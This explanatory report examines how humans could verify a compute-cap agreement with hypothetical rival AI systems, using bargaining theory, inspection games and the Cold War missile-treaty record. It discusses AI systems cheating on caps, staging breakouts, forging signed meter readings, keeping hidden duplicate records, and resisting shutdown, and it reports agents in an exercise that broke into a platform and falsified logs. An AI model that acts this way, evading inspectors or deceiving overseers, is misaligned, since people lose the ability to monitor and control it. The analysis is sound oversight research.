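# Verifying an agreement between humans and rival AI systems

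## The agreement, the parties and what it means to verify

In arms control, verification means judging whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. Governments have verified agreements on missiles and nuclear material for decades, and researchers now ask how verification could work for artificial intelligence. Most of them assume that the party under inspection is a state or a company. Fewer have studied whether human inspectors could tell if a group of AI systems with its own goals was secretly building something it had promised not to build.

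Suppose that a group of AI systems runs five data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips for training and running AI models. The group's goals conflict with human goals, and it is powerful enough that humans would rather bargain with it than fight it. This report calls such a group "rival AI systems". The two sides sign an agreement under which the AI systems will use no more than a fixed amount of computation each year for training, the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its performance. They will also restrict their work on improving themselves, such as research into designs for their successors. In return, humans guarantee them electricity, replacement chips and undisturbed use of the five sites. Human inspectors must check that the AI systems stay within the limits.

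The limit on training is easier to check than the limit on self-improvement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains that many proposals start from computing power, or "compute", because large-scale AI development needs big clusters of machines, which are easier to find and count than data or algorithms. The Board lists the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and ordinary use among the things outsiders could verify now or in the near future. It considers current techniques for examining a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party. This makes the limit on self-improvement hard to check, since an AI system thinking about how to redesign itself may use the same chips, in much the same way, as one drafting contracts.

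### Who inspects whom

Three situations are easy to confuse here, because people use the word "verification" for all of them.

Most proposals for AI verification, including the UN brief, are about states checking each other's AI programmes. The Board describes four ways to check a developer: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that provides evidence of what the chips did, and protection for whistleblowers. It also outlines a reporting scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the computing power would confirm the notification before granting access. Rival states would not trust each other's equipment, so the Board wants several countries to audit the hardware and software for backdoors. Experts disagree about whether verification built into chips could work between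 states. The optimists told the Board it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the pessimists said it was impossible.

Some of these methods depend on people inside the programme. A whistleblower is usually an employee, and a data centre run by AI systems may have no employees. The reporting scheme needs a separate company that owns the chips, but in the running example the inspected party controls them. Monitoring the supply of chips may carry over better to AI systems. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips by the Board's estimate, and as long as humans run the factories, they can count the chips sold.

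A second body of work concerns AI systems on hardware that humans own, where the developer can pause the model, copy it, read its output and test it in simulations. It includes research on AI control, which aims to keep a model safe even if it has bad intentions, and a newer discussion about paying models to cooperate, which Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes. A developer might offer a model money or compute in exchange for evidence that it had tampered with its own safety tests. Such a deal is workable because the developer can examine the evidence, whereas a promise not to kill people "seems impossible to verify", according to the article. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that AI systems would be wary of offers because developers have a strong incentive to trick them into revealing themselves. A deal with one chat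 session also might not bind other copies of the same model.

When AI systems control their own facilities, humans lose the power to pause, copy and read them at will. Almost nothing has been written about verification in this situation. The closest work is the philosopher Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies the bargaining model of war, a theory of why rivals sometimes fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. The power condition matters because much weaker systems would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with humans. He recommends closer monitoring of AI capabilities and a cap on their growth, which is nearly the agreement in the running example. But his subject is the causes of war.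 How inspectors would enforce a cap on an unwilling party is a separate engineering problem.

Goldstein also answers the objection that AI systems have no government and so could not act as a party. He suggests they might begin with strikes, then pool money, adopt voting rules and set up schemes for mutual protection. He means his analysis to cover a single powerful system, a swarm of identical ones or a government of different ones, but the difference matters to an inspector. If thousands of copies share five data centres and only some of them accept the agreement, a cap on the signatories achieves little. In the running example, the group is therefore responsible for every system that operates in its data centres or works under its direction elsewhere.

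This situation is hypothetical. As of December 2026 there is no public evidence of AI systems that control their own data centres, and nobody has signed an arms-control agreement with one. The closest events took place on human-owned machines. In one, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Evidence about rival AI systems with their own data centres therefore has to come from related subjects, and some of it will depend on conditions that those data centres lack.

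### Monitoring, declarations and errors

The UN brief uses "verification" broadly, for the ability of one party to attest to what another has done. Arms-control specialists often distinguish monitoring, which is collecting evidence, from verification, which is judging from that evidence whether a party is keeping the agreement. For example, using a power meter to find that one hall drew 20 megawatts all night is monitoring. Deciding whether the hall was training a model in breach of the cap is verification, and two honest people could disagree about that after reading the same meter.

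Inspectors usually start from a declaration, the inspected party's own statement of what it has and does. They then check what nuclear inspectors call its correctness and completeness. Say the AI systems declare 100,000 chips in their five data centres. If inspectors count 100,000 chips there and find them doing the declared work, the declaration is correct. It is still incomplete if the systems have a sixth data centre or rent capacity in another country (the UN brief mentions renting abroad as a way around hardware checks). Repeated counts at the five declared centres would not reveal a sixth.

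On-site inspection is the most direct way to test correctness. Inspectors enter a facility, count equipment, examine records and install instruments. But they need access, and the inspected party generally knows where they are and what they are looking at. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the connections between chips could measure energy use and patterns of communication, but they could not show what the chips were computing.

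States also monitor each other from outside, using satellites, radar and other equipment that they operate themselves without entering the other's territory. American and Soviet negotiators called these "national technical means". They are more useful for checking completeness. A satellite can photograph a new building with heavy power lines and large cooling units where nobody has declared a data centre. It cannot show what the chips inside are computing, and it may not distinguish a small hidden site from a warehouse. In the running example, the satellites would belong to human governments, so humans would also have to be confident that the AI systems had not gained access to the computers that process the images.

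With any of these methods, inspectors can miss a real violation or raise a false alarm about a party that has done nothing wrong. For a given test, reducing one error normally increases the other. Suppose an automatic check runs once a day in each of the five data centres and wrongly signals a violation 1% of the time. It would run 1,825 times a year, so an honest group of AI systems would face about 18 false accusations annually. Inspectors could make the check less sensitive, but it would then miss more real violations. A missed violation could permit a breakout, a rapid move to a prohibited capability before the other side can respond. A false alarm could destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping, and a party that expects 18 false accusations a year has less reason to sign.

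### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Inspectors cannot be in every hall at all times, so they will rely partly on records that the inspected party keeps. Cryptography offers some protection against later changes to those records.

Suppose a log entry reads "1 March, hall 3, 412 units of training compute". The AI systems do not want to reveal the figure immediately, because it might give away what they are working on. The inspectors want to be sure that nobody changes the entry before they ask to see it in June. A hash function can help because it turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, which is always 256 bits long with SHA-256, a common choice. If someone changes 412 to 413, the fingerprint changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint. The AI systems send the inspectors the fingerprint on 1 March and the entry itself in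 June. The inspectors then compute the entry's fingerprint and check that it matches the one they received in March.

There is a flaw in this. If the inspectors know that the figure lies somewhere between 0 and 999, they can hash all thousand possible entries in a moment and see which one matches. The AI systems can prevent this by adding a long random number to the entry before they hash it, and keeping that number secret until June. The hash is then a cryptographic commitment: it hides the figure for now, and it binds the AI systems to that figure later. (Bargaining theorists use "commitment problem" for something else, a party's inability to make its promises about the future believable.)

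A digital signature shows where data came from. Suppose a meter in hall 3 contains a secret key and uses it to compute a signature for each reading. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If it is valid, the holder of the secret key signed this exact reading and nobody has altered it since. If the AI systems extract the key from the meter, they can sign any reading they like.

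A matching hash does not show that the log entry is true. If hall 3 used 900 units on 1 March and the AI systems wrote down 412, the hash will still match in June. A signature from the AI systems would prove only that the false figure came from them. Inspectors need a measurement that the inspected party did not control, and getting one depends more on sensors than on cryptography.

Signatures also depend on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve in a reasonable time, an assumption that may not hold for a very capable AI system. At a meeting on 3 December 2026, US officials and leading AI companies discussed recent discoveries by those companies that, as the Brazilian news site TNOnline's *EUA* reports, have implications for the security of cryptography now in use. They repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat",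 in the words of the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. That is reassuring for now, but an agreement with rival AI systems would need signatures that stay secure for as long as the agreement lasts.

### AI agreements in December 2026

Binding verification would give one party a right to check the other that the other could not simply withdraw. Neither of the two prominent AI agreements of autumn 2026 provides it. Some governments require audits of AI companies, and the UN brief cites examples from the EU, the United States and China. Those rules apply to companies under a government's own authority, while an agreement between rivals has no such authority above it.

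The United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in late September, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. It was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry said the talks would cover risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later added sharing good practice in testing advanced models to the list of topics (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). These topics are useful for rivals to discuss, but they do not cap either country's AI programme, and an incident channel depends on each government's willingness to report its own accidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies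 to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. As of 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI but made no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session that month. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that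 the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Verification would be hard even with a full text, because a foreign observer can see a missile launch but not who or what decided on it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, comes closer to an inspection system. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary promises with four layers of controls and audits. At the December meeting, the companies set targets of forming internal teams and hiring external auditors by 31 December 2026, and of having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, CNA reports.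 They also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. The companies stressed that standards for auditing the controls still need development, according to TNOnline. Some auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should test. The companies choose and pay these auditors, which a party to an arms-control agreement would hardly accept from its rival. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. For now, a company that shut out its auditor would break a promise to the president but face no penalty under the accord itself.

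## Theory: what verification can do for a bargain

With no authority above them, humans and rival AI systems would each keep their promises only while doing so served their interests better than cheating or fighting. Inspectors matter to the extent that they change how these options compare. Political scientists have analyzed these incentives in detail for states, mostly to explain why wars happen.

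### Why a settlement should exist

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments fight when war destroys things both sides want, since they ought to find some settlement that leaves each better off. In his model, two sides dispute a pot worth 1. Side A would win a war with probability p, the winner takes the pot, and fighting has a cost for each side. A prefers peace if its share is larger than p minus its cost. B prefers peace if A's share is smaller than p plus B's cost. The shares in between make up the bargaining range. Fearon gives the example of two people who can either split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each person, so each does better with any split that gives them more than $30.

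Goldstein applies a variant of this model to humans and AI systems, in which war destroys a proportion d of the pot. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the pot, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives humans between 0.4 and 0.6. In general, the range for A's share runs from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). (Goldstein prints the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is B's value for war, and with his numbers it would put both ends of the range at 0.4.) The width of the range equals d, so the two sides have more room to settle when a war would destroy more.

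The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if the sides do not know it, that the pot is divisible, and that neither side is fond of gambling. Each side must like a guaranteed half of the pot at least as much as an even chance of everything or nothing. Fearon thinks this last assumption is safe for heads of state, with Hitler as a possible exception. It is less safe for an AI system. If a system's goal required control of nearly all the world's computing, half of it would be worth little to the system, and it might take the gamble. In the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) adds that some AI systems may follow a mix of decision rules that no simple set of preferences describes.

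### When the sides disagree about their strength

Now suppose that humans and AI systems each believe they have a 70% chance of winning. Each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war and will refuse anything less. The two demands add up to 1.12, but the pot holds only 1, so no split satisfies both. If each side were less overconfident and put its chances at 60%, each would demand 0.48, leaving a narrow range of deals both would accept.

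Fearon asks how rational opponents could disagree like this. If they had the same information, they should reach the same estimate, so at least one must know something the other does not. They could share what they know and settle, but each has a reason to mislead the other. A side that looks stronger gets a better deal, so it will claim to be strong whether or not it is, and its opponent will ignore the claim.

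One of his examples is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies but could not use it in the negotiations. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese statements about the quality of Japanese troops, and revealing Japan's plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to succeed.

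Inspectors can help by replacing a claim that nobody believes with evidence. If humans think the AI systems in the running example have 50,000 chips, and a supervised count finds 100,000, the humans have a reason to lower their estimate of their own chances. But strength depends on more than chips. Goldstein lists several reasons why it would be unusually hard to judge who would win a conflict between humans and AI systems. Scores on AI tests do not translate into chances of victory. The fighting might be largely over information and networks, for which there is little precedent, and there would be no record of earlier wars between the two sides. AI systems also tend to behave unpredictably in situations that differ from their training.

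Even perfect inspection would leave some disagreement. Fearon distinguishes between opponents who have different facts and opponents who reason differently from the same facts, and inspectors can only help with the former. Goldstein expects both, because he thinks AI systems and humans may analyse the same data in very different ways, and that many people will assume AI systems can never be more than docile servants. Someone who puts the human chance of victory at 100% will demand 0.8 of the pot. If the AI systems believe the odds are even and demand 0.4, the demands add up to 1.2 and there is no deal. Inspectors could count the AI systems' chips, but the count would not change the estimate of someone who thinks chips are irrelevant.

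Clifton describes an idealised remedy in which two countries disputing a territory both trust a simulator of the war they would fight. They could run the simulator and give the territory to the simulated winner instead of fighting. Trusting the simulator would be the hard part for humans and rival AI systems, because the side that understood it better might be able to bias it.

### When power is shifting

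Two sides can agree on exactly how strong each is and still go to war. Fearon's second explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a settlement to fighting, but at least one would later have a reason to break it.

In a two-round example, each round adds a new pot worth 1. If the sides fight in round one, the winner keeps both pots, but the war destroys 20% of each. Humans have a 0.7 chance of winning in round one, which will fall to 0.1 by round two if nothing limits the AI systems.

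War now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 to the humans. The most the AI systems can offer them for peace is the whole first pot, which is worth 1. In round two the AI systems will set the terms, and they need to leave the humans only what war would be worth to the humans by then, 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to the humans, so they attack.

| | Humans' total | AI systems' total |
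|---|---|---|
| War in round one | 1.12 | 0.48 |
| Peace without a cap, best case for humans | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Peace with a verified cap | 1.12 to 1.52 | 0.48 to 0.88 |

The AI systems lose badly from this war and would like to prevent it. They could promise the humans 0.8 of the first pot and 0.4 of the second. The humans would then get 1.2 and the AI systems 0.8, so both sides would do better than in a war. But in round two the AI systems can cut the 0.4 to 0.08, and the humans will have no better option than to accept. The humans can foresee this. As Fearon points out, a declining side in this position fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, even if it does not fear a later attack.

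Suppose a cap holds the humans' chance of winning at 0.7 in the second round, and inspectors can confirm this. War in that round would then still be worth 0.56 to the humans, so the AI systems could not make them accept less. Both sides would now prefer peace to war if the humans' share of the first pot were between 0.56 and 0.96.

An imperfect cap can be enough. With these numbers, the humans prefer to attack now only if their chance of winning in round two will be below 0.15. At 0.15, the best possible peace is worth 1 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 1.12, the same as war now. A cap that let their chance fall from 0.7 to 0.4 would still leave room for a deal.

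The example is sensitive to its assumptions. It assumes that both sides know the odds, that neither discounts the future, and that the cap limits power itself, whereas a real cap would limit training compute. If the humans' chance of winning today were 0.6, war now would be worth 0.96 to them, and they would accept the whole first pot whatever came later. A longer future makes war more attractive. With ten rounds, war now is worth 5.6 to the humans and peace at most 1.72. In Fearon's own version, which has endless rounds, the declining side attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is the declining side's loss from war, and δ, a number below 1, is the weight each side gives the next round relative to the present one. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the prospect of heavy losses does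 little to prevent war between patient opponents.

Goldstein expects large shifts in power because AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may come to improve themselves. He cites later work by Fearon arguing that rational opponents can often reach bargains during a gradual shift, since each small step leaves time to adjust the terms. So a cap that only slowed the growth of AI systems could still reduce the risk of war, though a sudden gain in ability from a better training method might undo that.

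He is more pessimistic about a dispute over the right to self-improve. Any compromise that allows some self-improvement also allows some shift in power, much as holding a strategic hill gives one side an advantage in the next dispute. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible issues are really commitment problems, and that seems right for this issue, which looks indivisible. The two sides could easily divide a training budget into units, but every unit granted this year affects next year's bargaining.

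Verification can show humans that a cap is failing, but it does not restore the cap, and they may find out too late for the information to help. Suppose inspectors find a breach during round one, when the humans' chance has already fallen to 0.6. War is now worth 0.96 to the humans, and the AI systems can still offer them a peace worth up to 1.08. Even knowing about the violation, the humans do best to accept the offer and let the shift continue.

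### How much detection it takes to deter cheating

Most violations would call for a response short of war. Humans might cut the electricity to a site or stop delivering replacement chips. The AI systems would then have to judge whether cheating is worth the risk of getting caught.

Say that undetected cheating gains them 10 and that detection costs them 100 and the gain. If inspectors detect cheating with probability q, its expected value is 10(1 − q) − 100q. This is zero when q = 10/110, or about 9%. Above that, a party that cares only about its average payoff has no reason to cheat. Inspectors could leave nine-tenths of the activity unchecked and still deter it, provided the checks are random and reliable and the penalty is real. (How many samples this takes is a statistical matter, and governments have argued for decades about how much detection is enough.)

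Somebody would have to investigate each alarm before imposing the penalty. If every alarm automatically brought a penalty of 100, an honest party in the running example would lose far more to the 18 or so false alarms a year than it could gain by cheating.

The timing of checks also matters, because the inspected party adapts to it. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed this in 1962 in one of the first studies of what are now called inspection games. In a small version, the inspector can make one inspection over two days, and the inspected party can cheat once and sees whether the inspector came. Undetected cheating is worth 1 to that party, detected cheating −1 and honesty 0. If the inspector always comes on the same day, the party can safely cheat on the other. The inspector's best plan is to come on the first day with probability one-third and otherwise on the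 second. The inspected party then gains one-third on average, whether it cheats on the first day or waits and cheats on the second only if the inspector has already come.

Random timing therefore reduces the gain from cheating only from 1 to one-third, because after a visit on the first day the other side knows there will be none on the second. If the inspector could check without the other side noticing, perhaps by picking one day's stored records at random, cheating on either day would carry a 50% chance of being caught and gain nothing on average. A 2002 survey of inspection games by Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir also covers cases in which measurement errors cause false alarms.

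In 2007, Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced a related idea into cryptography, the "covert adversary", which is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. Cryptographers had usually designed protocols either for participants who follow the rules or for attackers who will try anything. A protocol against a covert adversary only has to guarantee that honest participants will catch attempted cheating with some fixed probability, so it can be much more efficient than one that rules out cheating altogether. The idea would appeal to data centre inspectors for the same reason, since checking a small sample of records takes much less work than checking all of them.

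All of this assumes that someone can still impose the penalty. Suppose inspectors detect every violation but have only a 5% chance of doing so before the AI systems are too strong to punish. The expected value of cheating is then 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.5, so even perfect detection does not deter it. To deter cheating, the probability of detecting it while humans can still respond must exceed 9%. Daley (2026) makes this point in *Proving the Negative* about a possible agreement between the United States and China on large training runs. If monitors discover a prohibited run only after the model exists and has been copied, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

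A successful breakout might also be worth far more than 10. If it were worth 1,000 against a penalty of 100, inspectors would need to catch 91% of attempts in time. Humans could not simply raise the penalty to match, because they can take from the AI systems only what those systems have. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* describes the extreme case, in which AI systems already expect humans to switch them off. Threats of punishment do not deter these systems because they have nothing to lose. A heavy penalty is possible only if the agreement gives the AI systems something they would hate to lose.

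### Access that reassures and exposes

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states do not allow each other unlimited inspection, even though more detection should make a deal safer. States face a trade-off between transparency and security, because an inspector who enters a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. An agreement must give the monitoring side enough access to deter cheating while assuring the other side that this access will not make it an easier target.

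In their model, cheating comes to light either because it succeeds, which everyone notices at once, or because monitoring catches it first. Leaving out the small discount for future rounds, their condition for deterring it is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds before the next check, τ is the detection rate and k is what the cheater spends on an attempt. G is how much better off the cheater is after succeeding than after getting caught, and S is the surplus from the agreement, which the cheater loses when the cheating is discovered.

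With made-up numbers for the five data centres, let λ be 10%, k be 0.1 and S be 2. If G is 6, an attempt is worth 0.5 on average, and the detection rate has to be at least about 17%. If G is 20, it has to be at least about 94%. Suppose also that with any access good enough for a detection rate above 50%, humans would learn so much about the sites that they would rather attack than keep the agreement. A rate between 17% and 50% then works if G is 6, but no rate works if G is 20, so no deal is possible even though both sides would prefer one.

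For a data centre, the exposed information might include the layout of its power and cooling systems, or the weak points of its internal network. Inspection may be riskier for AI systems than for states, because inspectors could take away a working copy of a model, which they can't do with a government. A full copy of a model's internal numbers would be excellent evidence of what it can do, but humans could also run the copy, test it against thousands of offers and threats, and learn how the original would negotiate.

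Coe and Vaynman also conclude, surprisingly, that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a violation would leave the other side in the same position as if there had been no agreement, able to respond just as quickly. Three features of the model make this result less reassuring for an agreement with rival AI systems. The model assumes that a party can arm only modestly between checks, which would not hold if an AI system suddenly gained ability. It leaves out false alarms. It also assumes that the agreement does not strengthen the inspected party. In the running example, humans would supply the AI systems with chips and electricity, so the systems could begin a violation from a stronger position than if the two sides had never signed.

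The historical evidence for the trade-off is fairly good. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's belief that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, and France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers did manage to limit large warships, which they could count through espionage. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examined account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries, though the trade-off may explain only part of those races.

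Daley applies the trade-off to computing. The records that show whether a training run stayed under a limit could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its chips. Better analysis strengthens both uses, so an inspected party has to consider what its rival could infer from the stored data years later. Daley proposes "filterability", in which inspectors receive the answer about compliance separately from everything else, and the inspected party can check what they collected and kept. He admits that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile state. He also warns that verification cannot create an interest in restraint. A side that expects a permanent advantage from winning the race has little reason to accept monitoring, and this may be truer of rival AI systems than of China or the United States.

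### Trade as a partial substitute for inspection

Salib and Goldstein propose to change what the parties want, which would leave less for inspectors to do. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Humans would prefer to switch off or reprogram an AI system that uses resources for goals they do not share. Because the system can predict this, it has a reason to resist, which gives humans another reason to act first.

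They argue that a right not to be switched off would not solve the problem, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as the systems grew more capable. A single contract for peace would fail too, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, the victim could not sue. They recommend giving AI systems the ordinary economic rights that companies already have, which are to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans might then supply computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease, and go on to the next deal if both sides delivered. Each exchange is small enough for a court to handle, and an attack would end all future exchanges.

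This would reduce the need for inspection because, in Coe and Vaynman's model, trade adds to the surplus that a cheater stands to lose. If it doubled the surplus from 2 to 4 in the harder of the two cases above, the required detection rate would fall from 94% to about 42%. That is below the point at which access became too dangerous, so a deal that was impossible would become possible with the same sensors. The buyers can also judge much of the trade by its results. For example, they can test a drug without knowing what happened inside the data centre that designed it, though the test wouldn't show what else the data centre was doing.

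One objection is that repeated dealings deter an attack only while both sides expect to need each other. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't deter them, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate. Salib and Goldstein have a partial reply, since their traders, unlike the gunslingers, lose something valuable when a partner dies. But whether that loss deters an attack depends on how much the partner is worth and how risky the attack would be.

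Suppose trade with humans is worth 1 a year to the AI systems, and they value each year at 95% of the one before. All future trade is then worth 20. If a successful attack would bring them 30 and a failed one nothing, an attack with even odds is worth 15, so they will keep trading. When their chance of winning reaches 90%, the attack is worth 27 and trade no longer deters it. Trade also fails to deter an attack with even odds if human goods lose half their value, because future trade is then worth only 10.

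Salib and Goldstein expect humans to have something to sell for longer than many people think, partly because humans may stay better at some valuable activities even after AI systems overtake them at most others. They also say the best policy would be to delay powerful AI agents until developers can make them reliably safe, though they doubt the world will agree to this. Even if they are right about trade, trade protects humans only up to a certain level of AI power. With the numbers above, that level is reached when the AI systems have about a two-in-three chance of winning. Someone would still have to check how close the AI systems were to it.

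## The treaty record: what inspectors found and missed

In several arms-control cases, defectors, seized documents or later searches have revealed what the inspected side was doing. Inspections succeeded most clearly under the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Inspectors missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and nobody had the right to look for the Soviet biological programme. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq no longer had.

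### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. A plant at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, had assembled SS-20s and continued to assemble the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars, so American negotiators worried that an SS-20 could leave the plant inside an SS-25 canister.

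The INF Treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one plant in the other's territory, around the clock, for up to 13 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter and check any vehicle large enough to hold a banned item, but they could not enter the plant. American inspectors at Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union, worked in pairs along a 4.7-kilometre perimeter. Soviet escorts attended every measurement, and each side kept an original of the monthly report, according to the Federation's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*.

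American inspectors were looking for a 20-centimetre difference in length between the second stage of an SS-20 (2.87 metres) and that of an SS-25 (3.07 metres). They could weigh and measure railcars and use an X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure the stage inside its canister. Eight times a year, they could also pick a missile at random and look into the open canister. If the plant shipped 60 missiles a year and one was an SS-20, eight openings would have a 13% chance of finding it, which is above the 9% needed to deter cheating in the earlier example.

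CargoScan caused the worst dispute. By mid-1989, officials were telling the Los Angeles Times (1989) that complex instruments had caused delays and that the United States had sometimes engaged in "overkill". In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about whether the scanner was ready, and a missile left Votkinsk during the argument, according to The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*. Secretary of State James Baker intervened personally. The Los Angeles Times (1990) described the protest as "rooted in a narrow technical dispute" but probably the highest-level complaint yet made about the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides agreed on new procedures and the scanner was working by the end of the month. By then the inspectors had spent about 20 months at the gate without their main instrument, a period in which an AI developer might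 release several generations of models.

Both countries had destroyed all the missiles covered by the treaty by 1 June 1991, as Richter reports in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. INF monitoring at the gates ended in 2001, but the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* reports that American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) until December 2009. No evidence has emerged that an SS-20 left the plant in those 21 years. The record would look the same whether the inspections deterred such shipments or Soviet leaders had lost interest in the missile.

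The INF Treaty collapsed over a cruise missile, the 9M729, which the inspectors at Votkinsk could not see. American officials said in 2018 that Russia had tested it to long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some purposes, and to shorter range from a mobile one. In their view, Russia had combined the two sets of tests to develop a banned weapon. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*. An agreement that judged AI training runs one at a time would have a similar weakness, because a party could split a prohibited run into several permitted ones.

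### Counting warheads from outside

The SS-25 caused a second problem after it left the factory. The Soviet Union was converting some SS-20 bases to SS-25 bases, and a canister on a launcher might still have held an SS-20. An SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 only one. Warheads give off neutrons, and some pass through the canister wall, so the Soviets agreed to let inspectors measure the neutrons from outside.

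The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured missiles of both types at two Soviet bases, and Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. At later inspections the team measured each canister while its hosts watched, and both sides recorded the data. A missile passed if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also choose one canister at random to be opened.

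If three warheads gave off about three times as many neutrons as one, an SS-20 would have read about 200% above the SS-25 benchmark. The 50% margin could then allow for ordinary variation without letting a banned missile pass. The random opening was a safeguard in case someone had found a way to fool the detector.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that AI has no measurement comparable to the neutron readings, which trained experts could check against an objective standard. They call the missiles "externally identical", though the official history describes them only as similar.

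For the limit on self-improvement in the running example, this seems right. The training cap may be easier to verify, because large training runs tend to have recognisable patterns of power use and network traffic. But inspectors would need a benchmark from a hall that was certainly doing permitted work, and the AI systems could later change how their permitted work looked, whereas the Soviets could not so easily change how many neutrons a warhead gave off.

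### Missile-test telemetry

A missile on a test flight broadcasts measurements such as its acceleration and the times at which its stages separate. Engineers need this telemetry to judge the missile, and a rival with suitable antennas can record it too. The 1979 SALT II treaty banned encrypting telemetry when doing so would impede verification, but it did not specify which data this covered, so the country running the test could decide for itself what to encrypt.

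START I removed most of that discretion. For nearly every test, each side had to broadcast all its measurements without encryption or jamming. It could not send them in a narrow beam or store them in a capsule for later recovery. The two sides also exchanged recordings and the information needed to interpret them. If a recording was incomplete or unusable, the side that made it had 30 days to supply a new copy or explain the problem, according to START I's telemetry protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists.

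To escape detection, a false recording would have had to match a broadcast that the other side might already have captured. If a country had falsified the broadcast, its own engineers would have needed another source of the true figures, and the treaty prohibited the obvious ones. Inspectors of a data centre could similarly look for records that the AI systems need to be accurate for their own work, though it would be hard to make sure that the systems did not keep a second, accurate set.

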